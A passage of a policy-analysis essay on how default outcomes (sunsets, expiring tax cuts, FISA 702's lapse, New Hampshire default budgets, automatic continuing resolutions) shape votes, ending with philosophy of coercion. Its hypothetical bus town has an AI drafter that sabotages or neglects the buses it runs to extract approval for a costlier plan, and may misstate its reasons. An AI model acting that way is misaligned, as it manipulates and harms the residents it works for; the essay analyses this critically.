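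Legislators soon found sunset reviews expensive for what they achieved. Kearney (1990), in *Sunset*, counted 36 states that had adopted sunset laws, about a dozen of which had since repealed or suspended them. Licensing boards proved especially hard to end. Thornton and Timmons (2015), in *The De-Licensing of Occupations in the United States*, found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation, though sunset reviews gave states regular chances to do so. License holders care a great deal about keeping their licenses, and few customers turn up to argue the other side.

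Texas has had more success with sunset clauses than most states, abolishing or merging more than 80 agencies since 1977. One reason may be that agencies don't write their own renewal bills. A commission made up mostly of legislators, with its own staff, reviews each agency and recommends changes, which go into the renewal bill. This answers Romer and Rosenthal's objection, because the agency no longer has a monopoly on drafting.

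Politicians can use a sunset deadline to get an unrelated subject onto the agenda, but that doesn't guarantee the votes to pass it. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its session without renewing several agencies, including the board that licenses doctors. Dan Patrick, the lieutenant governor, had held back the renewal to force a special session on his priorities, among them a bill restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use. In the special session, legislators renewed the agencies but did not pass the bathroom bill.

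### The tax cuts that expired in 2025

In 2017 Congress cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% permanently, but cut taxes on individuals only until the end of 2025. *One Big Beautiful Bill?* (Gale, Page and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Republicans used reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by a simple majority. Under its rules, a bill can't add to deficits beyond a window of about ten years. Permanent cuts for individuals would have needed savings elsewhere, so the drafters let those cuts expire, without necessarily wanting them to.

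The expiry date made the tax cuts look cheaper in 2017, but it also created a bad default for 2025. About 62% of taxpayers would have paid more if the cuts had lapsed, according to *End of Trump tax cuts would see 62% pay more* (Adamczyk, 2024). The administration made this its main argument. The White House's *Here's What Happens if Trump Tax Cuts Aren't Extended* warned that "Americans will be stuck with the largest tax hike in history" and put the cost for an average family of four at $1,700.

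The renewal became law on July 4, 2025, six months before the deadline, and it contained much more than a renewal. According to the official ten-year figures to 2034 that Gale and colleagues give, extending and enlarging the individual tax cuts cost $3.9 trillion, and reviving business tax breaks from 2017 that had begun to phase out cost $0.8 trillion. About another $1.2 trillion went to new tax cuts and to spending on defense, the border and other things. Cuts to health programs, clean-energy credits, food aid and student aid paid for part of this. The law also raised the federal borrowing limit by $5 trillion, so a lawmaker who voted no would have risked a debt crisis as well as a tax increase.

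Polls in the summer of 2025 found the bill unpopular. CNN found 61% against it and 39% in favor, and the Pew Research Center found 46% against and 32% in favor. These results are what one would expect if people disliked both the package and the default, but they don't prove it, because the pollsters asked what people thought of the law, not whether they would rather have had the tax increase.

The drafters also benefited from how they counted the cost. Under the usual method, the cost of extending a temporary tax cut is the revenue the Treasury would have collected if it had expired. Senate Republicans instead assumed the cuts would continue anyway and counted the cost as zero. That kept $3.8 trillion of revenue losses out of the official estimate, according to TaxProf Blog's *Driessen*, which excerpts an article by the tax analyst Patrick Driessen. It also let the Senate make the cuts permanent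 by a simple majority, because on paper they no longer added to deficits. The drafters treated expiry as the default when they sought votes by warning of a huge tax increase, but treated continuation as the default when they counted the cost.

It is harder to say how much the deadline mattered. Republicans had won the White House and both chambers in 2024, and most of them wanted the cuts extended whatever the date. Democrats had seen the expiry as a chance to renegotiate or undo part of the 2017 law, and they might have done so with a few more seats. The deadline was probably most useful for putting pressure on reluctant Republicans, since the vice-president had to break a tie in the Senate. In return for their votes, some Republicans from high-tax states got the limit on deducting state and local taxes temporarily raised from $10,000 to $40,000. That increase will expire, as will new deductions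 for tips and overtime, so the law creates new deadlines. Making its temporary parts permanent would add about $1.4 trillion to its ten-year cost.

The health-insurance subsidies behind the autumn shutdown expired on the same night, December 31, 2025. The research group KFF had estimated that the average subsidized customer's premium payments would more than double without them, which is also a frightening default. But the subsidies were a Democratic policy, and Democrats no longer controlled what came to a vote. So an expiry date helped the party that controlled the agenda when the date arrived, rather than whoever had written the original law, and it helped only with policies the controlling party wanted to keep.

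### A surveillance law that expired without stopping

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the phone calls and emails of foreigners abroad, with the help of American companies and without a separate court order for each target. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025. They also pick up messages between those targets and Americans, and the FBI can search those messages without a warrant. Critics in both parties want to require a warrant.

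Congress wrote a sunset into FISA Section 702 in 2008 so that it would have to review the law's surveillance powers, and the reviews have had some effect. When Congress last renewed the law, in 2024, it made binding the FBI's internal rules for approving searches for Americans' data. The FBI reported 119,383 of these searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The FBI had adopted many of the rules before the renewal, though, so the fall can't all be due to the sunset.

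The FISA renewal was due to expire on April 20, 2026. House Republican leaders, who controlled what reached the floor, tried to pass extensions without votes on reform. Members of their own party defeated versions lasting five years and 18 months (Michigan Public, 2026). After a 10-day extension, the House passed a three-year bill by 235 votes to 191. Peller and Pecorin (2026) reported in *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* that the bill increased the penalties for abuse. The Senate would not accept it, and Congress settled for a 45-day extension hours before the 10-day one ran out.

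Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic, let the last extension through in exchange for a promise from the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee to press for the release of a secret court opinion about the program within 15 days (Nextgov, *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal*, 2026). Seven weeks later, the opinion still appeared to be unpublished, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

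As the new June 12 deadline approached, supporters of Section 702 warned that letting it lapse would be a disaster. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) quoted the heads of the armed forces, who said that losing the power would "degrade our worldwide combat lethality." The government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the program.

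But the default was much milder than the warnings suggested. The program runs on yearly approvals from a special court, and the law keeps each approval valid until its own end date even if the statute expires first. The court had issued a new approval on March 17, 2026. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026), a paper by a legal institute that wants a warrant rule, notes that the court had already settled the question in 2008. Yahoo had refused to cooperate after an earlier surveillance law lapsed, and the court ordered it to comply. A company that refused now could face fines of $250,000 a day. Demand Progress's *The April 20 FISA deadline is Fake* (2026), a campaign group's memo to congressional offices, says the deadline was real for the statute but not for the program.

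Lawmakers who understood this had little reason to accept a bill they disliked, and many asked for concessions. Trump had named Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, as acting head of the intelligence agencies. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, said, "Pulte's gotta go before anything else should happen," according to Deseret News (2026). Some conservative Republicans held out for substantial reforms. Trump said he would oppose an extension unless Congress paired it with an election bill, according to ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* (2026). The House voted down the last extension on June 11, and the law expired the next night for the first time since 2008, but surveillance continued.

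The drafters of the renewal gained almost nothing from the deadline, because the other side could wait. Pulte's appointment lost them Democratic votes, but it can't be the whole explanation because, as the Brennan Center noted, House leaders had already failed twice before Trump announced it. Supporters of the law could reasonably answer that a grace period hides real harm. When the court's approval ends on March 17, 2027, the government will generally need an individual order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and it couldn't get those orders for anything like 350,000 people.

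In late 2026 the law's supporters were looking for a different default. According to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026), Republican Senator Mike Rounds wanted to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. A senator who objected to warrantless searches would then have to vote against the whole defense bill. The Democratic majorities elected in November would take over in January, and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a supporter of the program, urged Congress to act before then because "it's going to be a very different 702" that passes next year. In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026), Wyden said he had never felt so close to real reform. He and other critics opposed any renewal before January that lacked major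 changes, and they could refuse one until March 17 without stopping the surveillance.

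## Defaults that continue a policy, and who calculates them

The bus town could remove its July 1 deadline by changing its charter so that the old levy stays in force for another year after a no vote. That would be a *continuation default*, a rule under which rejection carries the previous policy or budget forward. Oregon's school districts got one with the safety net of 1987. The change would take away the drafter's most frightening threat, but the town would still have to decide what continues. Last year's funding won't cover the same bus service if fuel and wages cost more, and the town may have since signed contracts it has to honor.

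### The same dollars, the same buses or the same promises

Suppose the pivotal voter already has the $100 budget she wants, the drafter wants $160, and costs rise 3% a year. All amounts below are in the prices of the year she approved that budget.

If the charter carries forward the same number of dollars, a no vote next year leaves the town with what $97 used to buy, and the voter will accept anything up to $103. The drafter gains little, and the gain doesn't build up, because a year later inflation has reduced the value of the $103 to almost exactly $100 and she will accept hardly any increase. The drafter can ask for a lot more if the town goes several years without a new plan.

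| Years since voters last approved a budget | What the frozen $100 buys | The most she will accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $97 | $103 |
| 5 | $86 | $114 |
| 10 | $74 | $126 |
| 20 | $55 | $145 |

A drafter could bring this about by proposing nothing, or by proposing budgets that it knows will fail. It would have to run a shrinking service in the meantime, so the tactic suits only a patient drafter. Inflation also erodes the drafter's gain after it wins. If it gets $126 after ten years, she can reject every increase for the next eight, until inflation has brought the frozen sum back to what she wanted.

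If the charter adjusts the default for prices, a voter who has her $100 is safe, because rejecting a plan always leaves her with $100 in real terms. But the adjustment also preserves any increase that the drafter won through an earlier threat. Without the adjustment, a default of $130 would be worth less than $100 in nine years, while with it the default would still be worth $130 for as long as the drafter refused to propose a cut.

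A charter could also carry forward last year's budget plus whatever the town already owes under laws and contracts. This default can grow faster than prices. *Nonlinear Fiscal Transitions and the Dynamics of Public Expenditure Reform* (2026) describes government spending as a baseline of commitments, such as benefits, negotiated wages and unfinished projects, plus whatever the government chooses to change. The baseline can rise for years without a new decision. In the bus town, if the AI system could sign a maintenance contract that added $8 per resident, a no vote would leave the contract in place and produce a budget of $108.

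A default of $92 would also have left the town spending $108, because the voter would have accepted that much. A drafter who calculated the default could therefore gain by setting it too low or too high, so voters would need to check for both.

### New Hampshire's formula

Many towns and school districts in New Hampshire vote on their budgets by official ballot. Residents first hold a "deliberative session," where attendees can amend the proposal. Everyone then votes yes or no on the amended version, usually in March, and the ballot lists the default next to the proposed amount. If the proposal loses, the default takes effect, though officials may call one special meeting to consider a revised budget.

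New Hampshire law sets the default budget by a formula, which the New Hampshire General Court's *House Bill 1575* (2026) restates. Officials start with the operating budget that voters authorized for the previous year. They add or subtract changes in debt payments, contracts and other obligations that the town has already taken on or the law imposes. Then they subtract one-time spending and pay for any jobs that the proposed budget eliminates. They must follow the formula even if the default comes out higher than their proposed budget.

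Most of this is bookkeeping, but some of it calls for judgment. The law defines one-time spending as spending "not likely to recur," which clearly covers a new fire truck but may not cover a consultant hired two years in a row. Officials also influence the default through the budget they propose. If it keeps a vacant job that the town is trying to fill, the default includes the money for that job too.

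The law limits this discretion mainly through disclosure. Officials must fill in a state form that gives the reason for each change, make the details available to voters, and present the default at the first budget hearing. Voters can't amend the default, but officials can adjust it in response to relevant new information until the ballots go to the printer.

The governing body, meaning the select board or school board, ordinarily calculates the default. Some towns also have a budget committee, a separate group that prepares the budget for the ballot, and until 2026 such a town could vote to have the committee calculate the default as well. House Bill 1575, which became law on June 13, 2026 without the governor's signature, automatically transfers the calculation to the committee in every official-ballot town that has one. Most affected towns will first vote under the new rule in March 2027.

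The new law moves the calculation of the default from the board that spends the money to the committee that writes the proposal. This makes sense if one fears that boards inflate the default, but in these towns one body now produces both numbers that voters choose between. A frugal committee would have an interest in a low default. Suppose it wanted $80, the town wanted $100, and it could justify a default of $85. By proposing no more than $85, it could keep both options below what the town wanted. Residents at the deliberative session could still raise the proposal, and the formula leaves limited room to manipulate the default.

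The same legislature considered changing the formula. The New Hampshire General Court's *House Bill 1224* (2026), as the House passed it, would have removed from the default any money for jobs that were already empty before voters approved the previous budget. Suppose a parks department has ten jobs budgeted at $70,000 each, and two have been vacant for two years while the town looks for candidates. The existing formula puts $700,000 in the default, while the bill would have put in $560,000. A town can generally move money within its budget, so it can spend the extra $140,000 on something else.

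The bill would also have counted what current employees actually earn, without raises they received after the last budget vote. If officials had moved money out of a budget line to pay for a one-time purchase, that line would have shrunk by the same amount. The House made an exception for vacant public safety jobs, including town jobs with snow removal duties. Towns could have kept the money for those jobs in the default, but they could have spent it only on those jobs and would have had to use any left over to reduce taxes. The Senate sent the bill for further study in May, and it did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1224 (2026)* (2026).

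### The budget that was smaller than its default

The Mascenic school district, which serves the towns of New Ipswich and Greenville, shows what the formula does when voters keep saying no.

| Vote | Budget on the ballot | Default | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | $20.45 million | $21.15 million | Rejected |
| March 2025 | $22.34 million | $21.96 million | Rejected |
| March 2026 | $23.9 million | $23.4 million | Rejected |

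In 2024 residents at the deliberative session cut $1 million from the proposal, which left it $700,000 below the default. Saari (2025), in *Mascenic deals again with default budget*, recalls that district officials then encouraged people to vote against the budget on the ballot. Voters rejected it, and the district got the larger default budget.

A resident who wanted to save money should have voted yes that year. Assuming voters disliked a dollar over their preferred budget as much as a dollar under it, anyone who preferred a budget below $20.8 million, halfway between the proposal and the default, was better off with the proposal. We can't tell from the result how many no voters wanted the larger budget and how many voted no out of habit to object to school spending. Officials had good reason to campaign for a no vote, and explaining that the default was higher was also honest.

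At the deliberative session, a roomful of residents could rewrite the board's proposal but not the default, so their cut to the proposal had no effect.

In the next two years the default was cheaper, and voters chose it again. The Monadnock Ledger-Transcript reported that in 2026 New Ipswich voted 981 to 623 against the budget, which outweighed Greenville's 135 to 92 vote in favor. The superintendent had warned that the default could mean fewer staff and the end of middle school sports. Voters may not have believed the warning, or may have thought saving about 2% was worth the risk.

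Although voters had not approved an operating budget since before 2024, the default grew by more than 10% in two years, from $21.15 million to $23.4 million. Some of that growth came from a teachers' contract that voters approved separately in 2025, because the formula then counted its cost as an obligation. In 2026 voters rejected a contract for support staff, so the default did not include its raises. Separate votes also let people be more specific than a single yes or no allows. On the day New Ipswich rejected the budget, it voted 908 to 678 to spend $192,000 on a construction trades program at the high school.

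Another New Hampshire law sets a much stricter default, and it applies to the people who write the budget. House Bill 564, which Governor Kelly Ayotte signed on June 19, 2026, requires the offices that administer the state's school districts to put their own budgets to a separate vote, as DeWitt (2026) explains in *New law allows NH voters to veto school administrator pay increases*. If voters reject the budget, the office gets the same funding as last year, with no raises, new jobs or new programs.

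This default affects administrators' own pay, whereas a halt to the buses would not affect the AI system. Eric Pauer, who leads a group that campaigned for laws to restrain school spending, called asking for more "a bit of a gamble," because an office that wants to add a job puts everyone's raises at risk. Democrats in the legislature objected that the rule would also block reasonable new programs, and administrators said their costs had grown because pupils needed more specialized help after the pandemic. A pay freeze might eventually hurt pupils too, if good administrators left for other states.

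### Who acts after the defeat

If voters in a New York school district reject a budget in May, the district can hold another vote in June on the same proposal or a changed one. If that fails as well, the district must adopt a contingency budget, which cannot raise more in property tax than the year before.

In Lyndonville, a district of 620 pupils near Lake Ontario, voters rejected a $19.2 million budget by 172 to 129 on May 19, 2026. It would have raised taxes by 2.5%. They rejected the same budget again on June 16, by 327 to 292 (Rivers, 2026, *Lyndonville’s school budget voted down second time, forcing contingency budget*). Turnout doubled, and the yes share rose from 43% to 47%. Repeating the same request had worked for some Oregon districts, which faced much worse defaults.

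Lyndonville had to cut $266,495, about 1.4% of the proposed budget. The superintendent, Heather Lyon, did not expect layoffs but said the district might have to reduce clubs, field trips, equipment purchases and the use of its buildings by outside groups. As in Hillsboro, the district's leaders still choose most of the changes residents will notice. The default is also tighter in years when costs rise quickly, because the tax total stays the same. A district that lost the budget vote several years in a row would have a frozen tax total, like the bus town in the table above.

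When New Jersey voters reject a school budget, the municipal council reviews it and decides how much tax to raise for it, so neither the voters nor the school board makes the decision. The board can appeal to the state's education commissioner if the cuts are too deep. In 2010 the commissioner, Bret Schundler, promised to support districts whose essential programs were in danger, according to a State of New Jersey question-and-answer page.

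Under this rule, nobody knows the exact default when they vote. Suppose a failed plan in our bus town goes to a council. If the voter is sure the council will pick the $100 she wants, she can reject any other plan. If she thinks the council is equally likely to pick $80 or $120, she expects to lose 20 points either way, so she will accept a plan of $120. How well the rule protects her depends on how well the council knows what residents want and whether it is independent of the drafter. The council also has more information than a fixed formula does, because it sees how badly the plan lost.

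Most New Jersey districts no longer hold these votes. New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 202* let districts move their school elections to November, and those that did no longer need voter approval for an ordinary budget that stays within the state's limit on tax increases. New Jersey Legislature's *NJ A226*, a January 2024 bill, would have brought the vote back for them.

Chile's national budget has a default that favors the drafter, the president, much more. Under the constitution, if Congress doesn't pass a budget within sixty days of receiving the president's proposal, the president's version takes effect. Congress can't increase spending, but it can cut many items if a majority agrees on the cuts. This default rules out a shutdown, and it gives the president no reason to make concessions to a divided Congress.

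In the bus town, a rule like Chile's would make the AI system's plan the default even when residents voted it down. Since residents can't amend plans either, their vote would have no effect. A charter might say that "the plan continues" after a failed vote without specifying whether that means last year's plan or the new one. Residents would have a veto only if it meant last year's plan.

### The argument over automatic funding in Congress

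After the long government closures of fiscal year 2026, US senators revived the idea of an "automatic continuing resolution," a default that would extend existing funding without Congress having to pass a stopgap each time. The Senate had blocked one such bill by 37 votes to 61 on September 29, 2025, two days before the autumn shutdown began, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Rejects GOP Proposal to Permanently Prevent Shutdowns* (2025).

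Senators James Lankford, a Republican, and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, introduced a different version with 19 other senators on May 21, 2026. Under the U.S. Senate's *Prevent Government Shutdowns Act of 2026* (2026), most programs whose funding lapsed would keep receiving money at the previous rate, in successive 14-day periods, until Congress passed a spending bill. Food aid and benefits that people are legally entitled to would instead get whatever it cost to keep them at their current level.

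The bill moves the discomfort from the public to the negotiators. While automatic funding lasted, members of Congress, their staff and the White House budget office couldn't travel on official money, apart from one trip back to Washington. Neither chamber could adjourn for more than 23 hours. They could take up almost nothing except spending bills and the debt limit, although after 30 days the Senate could consider cabinet and Supreme Court nominees. A waiver of these limits would need a two-thirds vote and last no more than seven days, according to *Lankford, Hassan Team Up to End Government Shutdowns and Hold Congress Accountable* (Office of Senator James Lankford, 2026). Lankford said an earlier version had come within three votes of passing.

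The most detailed criticism is in the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *An Automatic Continuing Resolution Is Not a Good Solution for Government Shutdowns*. The center, a research group that generally favors more spending on low-income people, objects first to freezing funding. When Congress writes a temporary bill, it adds exceptions for programs that need more money, but an automatic version would have none. Without these exceptions, some families would have lost help with their rent, because rents rise while a frozen sum doesn't. Fischler (2026) reports in *Spending deal freezes Trump proposal to gain power over federal grants* that the stopgap running to December 11, 2026 also has exceptions, including extra money for shipbuilding, disaster relief, and food for mothers and young children.

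The center also argues that a freeze would help anyone who wants to spend less, because they could block every new bill and let inflation reduce the real value of spending without ever voting for a cut. A president could do this by veto. For 2026 the Trump administration proposed cutting non-defense programs by 21%, but Congress raised them by 1.1%. If a freeze had been the default, the president could have vetoed the increase and kept spending level without a government shutdown.

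Judging by those figures, a one-year freeze would have mattered little overall, leaving spending about 1% below what Congress approved. It would have hurt some programs more. Congress gave the transportation and housing departments nearly 7% more that year, mostly because rents had risen. A longer freeze would also do more harm. At 3% inflation, a program frozen for three years would lose about 8% of its purchasing power.

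The most serious objection concerns who would calculate the default. The bill tells the government to take "only the most limited funding action" needed to keep programs going, and to award no grants that would "impinge on final funding prerogatives." Temporary bills often contain such language to stop agencies from spending money in a few weeks that Congress might want to use differently. But the center argues that if automatic funding could renew itself all year, a president could read this language as permission to hold back most of the money for programs he disliked. A court might reject that reading, but a program could run short of money long before the court ruled. The center says earlier versions of the bill had no such clauses.

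The pressure would also fall unevenly. The bill exempts Congress from the restrictions once it has passed a full set of spending bills and is waiting for the president's signature. If he vetoes one, the restrictions return. The president would lose only his budget staff's travel, while Congress would have to stay in Washington and try again.

Senator Patty Murray also opposes the bill for a more partisan reason. *Lankford-Hassan Prevent Government Shutdowns Act of 2026* (2026), which sets out her case, warns that Democrats would give up one of their few ways to force President Trump to negotiate. Her party had just used that power, with mixed results.

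At a House hearing in July 2026, Representative Rosa DeLauro called automatic funding "permission never to finish the process at all," according to Roll Call's *Appropriators ponder alternatives to annual shutdown threats* (2026). Research on American states by Klarner, Phillips and Muckler gives her some support, since states where lateness had worse consequences for lawmakers passed fewer late budgets. Shalanda Young, a former White House budget director, pointed out that under stopgap funding the Army and Navy can't start long-term purchases, and state and local governments wait for heating aid and other grants.

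Lankford replied that his bill would keep lawmakers in the capital, with a quorum call every day, while federal workers still got paid. Another supporter, quoted in the Office of Senator James Lankford's *What They Are Saying*, made an argument closer to the setter model, that the threat of a shutdown pushes members to vote for bills they had no chance to read or amend. On this view, the present default strengthens the few leaders who write the final text, and a milder one would let ordinary members say no.

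Both sides are probably partly right. A continuation default would weaken whoever drafts the last-minute spending bill and strengthen whoever is content with last year's amounts. It would also help federal workers, whose unions support the bill that would create the default. Americans for Prosperity, which wants a smaller government, also supports that bill, which is at least consistent with Murray's suspicion about who would gain.

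The center concedes that a default adjusted for inflation or economic growth would reduce the damage from a freeze. It would still oppose one, because the money would stay divided among programs as in the past, and opponents of anything new could wait.

### The price of lock-in

Economists also have a case for letting policies continue that doesn't depend on avoiding shutdowns. Bowen, Chen and Eraslan (2014), in *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending*, model two parties that divide a fixed budget each year between a public good and payments to their own supporters. They compare *discretionary* spending, which ends unless the parties renew it, with *mandatory* spending, which continues unless they change it, as Medicare does in the United States. In their model, mandatory programs lead to more spending on the public good. Before either party knows who will hold power, both expect to be better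 off with mandatory programs if they are patient, power changes hands often, and their views aren't too far apart.

A two-party version of the bus town shows why. Suppose the Transit Party wants $120 and the Taxpayers' Party wants $80. Each year one of them, chosen at random, proposes a budget, and the other can veto it. Each party's loss is the square of the distance between the budget and the amount it wants, so it dislikes one large miss more than two misses half as large.

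If a veto means no buses, the party in charge gets exactly the budget it wants, because the other party prefers that budget to nothing. The budget then jumps between $80 and $120 as control changes. If instead a budget of $100 continues after a veto, neither party can change it. Both parties gain from this stability, because each loses 400 points every year instead of losing nothing in some years and 1,600 in others, for an average of 800.

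Continuing the current policy by default becomes a problem when needs change. *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions* (Bowen, Chen and colleagues, 2016) extends the analysis to parties whose wishes shift over time. Suppose that next year each party will want $10 less, because a factory is closing and fewer people will commute. The Transit Party will then want $110 and the Taxpayers' Party $70. A budget of $100 will still lie between them, so one of them will veto any change, and the town will go on spending $100. Both would be better off with $105 this year and $95 next year, which would reduce the Transit Party's loss over the two years from 500 to 450 and the Taxpayers' Party's from 1,300 to 1,250. But if they agreed only on this year's $105, the Transit Party would veto the cut next year.

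Fear of lock-in can even stop a change that everyone wants now. Suppose the budget is $80, and a bridge closure makes both parties want $100 this year. Next year the Transit Party will want $140 and the Taxpayers' Party $60. If the budget rises to $100, it will stay there, and the Taxpayers' Party will lose 1,600 points next year. If the party vetoes the increase, it will lose 400 points this year and 400 next year. So it vetoes, and the buses are overcrowded even though both parties think $80 is too little this year.

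Bowen and colleagues find that the parties can avoid these losses if they can choose which part of a budget continues. In the bridge example, they could keep the permanent budget at $80 and add $20 that expires after a year. In the factory example, they could make $95 permanent and add $10 for this year only. When needs will rise, the parties can instead temporarily cut a permanent program.

If the parties are planning for more than two years, they need several expiry dates, and a well-chosen set of sunset clauses is enough. If nobody can predict how needs will change, the parties can agree on a rule that ties spending to conditions. For example, an American law from the early 1970s lets unemployment benefits last longer when unemployment is high. In the model, the first proposer chooses an efficient rule of this kind, and it lasts because no later proposer can find a change that both parties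 like.

A bus-town default could work in the same way, rising or falling with fuel prices and passenger numbers. That would prevent much of the damage from a frozen sum without locking in a service the town had outgrown. But the model assumes two parties that take turns proposing and can veto each other, so each has a reason to want a rule that is fair to whoever is out of power. The AI system never loses the right to draft, so it would have a strong incentive to suggest a formula that drifted toward its own $160. It would also count the passengers used in that formula.

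## When a yes vote counts as consent

A plan can pass just because the default is worse, whatever formula or deadline sets that default. Whether the town has consented to the plan also depends on how the default came to be so bad.

Suppose the bus town's charter keeps the $100 plan in place after a no vote. The pivotal voter wants $100, so she would lose nothing from a no vote if the buses ran well. By May, though, the buses break down so often that she would lose 30 points under the $100 plan. The AI proposes a $125 plan that repairs the fleet. She would lose 25 points under that plan, so she votes yes and it passes.

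The buses could be in that state because the AI damaged them, by selling the spare parts and canceling the mechanics' contract, or because it neglected them, by skipping repairs that the $100 budget covered. Or a flood could have swamped the depot, in which case the repairs add $10 per resident to the budget and a $110 plan would also fix the buses.

In the setter model these are all the same vote, because the default and the proposal are the same in each case. Telling them apart requires a *baseline*, the situation we compare a proposal with to decide whether it helps or harms the voter. The $125 plan leaves her 5 points better off than broken buses would, but 25 points worse off than she was with the working buses she used to have.

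### Threats, offers and what a person is owed

Philosophers have argued about baselines since 1969, when Robert Nozick published an essay called "Coercion." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* simplifies his conditions. Roughly, one person coerces another if he credibly claims that he will make some choice worse for her, and she avoids that choice partly for that reason. The bus AI doesn't seem to meet these conditions, because it never told residents that it would punish a no vote, and it had already done the harm by May. Its ballot proposal was only to fix the buses for more money, which sounds like an offer.

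A threat would make someone worse off than the baseline, and an offer would not. Nozick took the baseline to be the "normal or natural or expected course of events," but "normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In his best-known example, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning for no reason proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how people ought to treat each other.

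Residents who have put up with bad buses for years are in a similar but much milder position, because working buses for an extra $25 are better than what they have come to expect. If the baseline were whatever usually happens, a drafter could turn a threat into an offer by neglecting the service for long enough.

Nozick proposed using whichever of the two baselines the recipient prefers, which here means working buses. But preferences alone can't set the baseline. Most customers would like free electricity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but a company that cuts off people who don't pay is not normally coercing them.

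The political philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in his 1987 book *Coercion* that a proposal coerces someone if she has no reasonable choice but to accept it, and if the proposer would leave her worse off than a baseline when she refuses. That baseline is what she ought to have, which usually means what she has a right to, so withholding something he owes her counts as much as hurting her. In his remarks for Denver University Law Review's *Symposium on Coercion* (1997), Wertheimer describes someone who finds a drowning man and offers to save him for $10,000. If the rescuer has a duty to save him for nothing, the proposal is a threat, even though accepting it is the only sensible thing to do.

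On this account, the pivotal voter's baseline is a working network, because the $100 budget paid for one. The AI's plan leaves her 25 points below that baseline. It matters little whether the AI broke the buses or failed to repair them, because it owed the town the repairs.

It is harder to say whether a voter in an election had a reasonable choice. A resident with a car could live with broken buses for a year, but one who takes the bus to dialysis three times a week could not, so the same ballot might coerce only the second. The broader term *extracted consent* suits elections better. It means approval that a drafter wins by making the default worse or letting it get worse.

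The AI extracts the town's approval only if the plan passes because the AI failed to keep the buses in good order. Suppose 5,300 of the town's 9,999 voters say yes, and 600 of them would have said no if the buses had been working. Without those 600, the plan would have had 4,700 votes, short of the 5,000 it needed, so the AI extracted the town's approval. If only 200 would have said no, the plan would have passed anyway, and the AI would have failed to do its job without extracting approval. Nobody can directly observe how many votes the breakdowns changed. A survey could ask residents how they would have voted with working buses, but some of them wouldn't know, and others might have voted no out of anger at the breakdowns.

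### The flood, the tugboat and the lifeguard

After a flood, the AI is more like a tugboat captain in another of Wertheimer's cases, who comes upon a ship in distress. The rescue is fair if he charges the normal towing fee, but if he charges far more, he exploits the ship's owner, even though both sides still gain. In the town, $110 corresponds to the normal fee, and the other $15 in the AI's plan has nothing to do with the flood.

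However, a passing tugboat doesn't work for the ship, while the AI works for the town. The AI may be more like a lifeguard, whom the town already pays to rescue swimmers. If the charter makes the AI responsible for running the network, residents are entitled to a plan that repairs the flood damage at cost, and demanding $15 more is a threat. If the AI's only job is to write plans, demanding the extra $15 may be unfair, but it is not a threat.

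According to *Coercive Offers*, the philosopher Hillel Steiner proposed comparing what happens if someone accepts a proposal, what happens if she refuses it, and what would have happened if nobody had made it. When the levy runs out on June 30, the buses will stop if residents refuse the AI's plan, just as they would have if the AI had written no plan. By Steiner's test the plan is therefore an offer, however much it costs. Residents may still have a complaint against the council that chose the expiry date. Wertheimer treats that as a separate issue, because justice may require society to put someone in a better position without requiring this particular proposer to do it.

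Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, rejected moral baselines. He argued that if coercion depends on rights, a dispute about coercion becomes a dispute about rights and no longer addresses what is wrong with coercion, which is that it takes away freedom. He asked instead whether the proposer had actively prevented the other person from being in a better position. In one of his examples, a factory owner kidnaps a man, abandons him on an island and offers him a bad job there. A rival factory owner on the island, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, makes the same offer. Zimmerman thinks both may exploit the man, but only the kidnapper coerces him.

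An AI that damages the buses is like the kidnapper, but if a flood damages them, the AI is like the rival. Neglect is harder to classify because Zimmerman distinguishes preventing people from having something from merely not giving it to them. He also discusses a debtor who has owed money for so long that the lender has given up hope of getting it back. The debtor offers to repay it if the lender does an unpleasant job for him. Zimmerman counts this offer as coercive because the debtor is keeping the lender from having the money. But the debtor has only failed to pay, which is hard to see as prevention unless the lender has a right to the money. Repairs that the town has already paid for are the same kind of debt, so judging the neglect case seems to require a moral baseline after all.

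Zimmerman's test is more useful for cases of monopoly. He is inclined to say that a man who quietly corners the market in penicillin and charges a sick customer an outrageous price coerces the customer. If an accident had destroyed everyone else's penicillin, the same price would be exploitation but not coercion. Similarly, even if the AI did not cause the flood, it might be the reason nobody else repairs the buses. If the depot manager could have dried out the engines by June and the AI used its authority to stop her, it denied the town a better default. In the decay model, too, the drafter gained only because nobody else could make repairs.

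He also thinks motive sometimes matters. A prosecutor coerces a defendant if he brings a serious charge to frighten him into a plea bargain, but not if he brings the charge because he believes he can prove it and later offers a bargain. This test would be hard to apply to an AI system, because the reasons it gives for skipping a repair may not be its actual reasons. Wertheimer's baseline doesn't depend on motive. A budget and a maintenance log could show that the AI left out work the town had paid for.

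### Better than the default

The pivotal voter gained by voting yes, whatever the AI had done beforehand. If a court struck down the $125 plan, she would be back with the broken buses and lose 30 points instead of 25. Anyone who wants to protect her by declaring her consent invalid has to explain what she would get instead.

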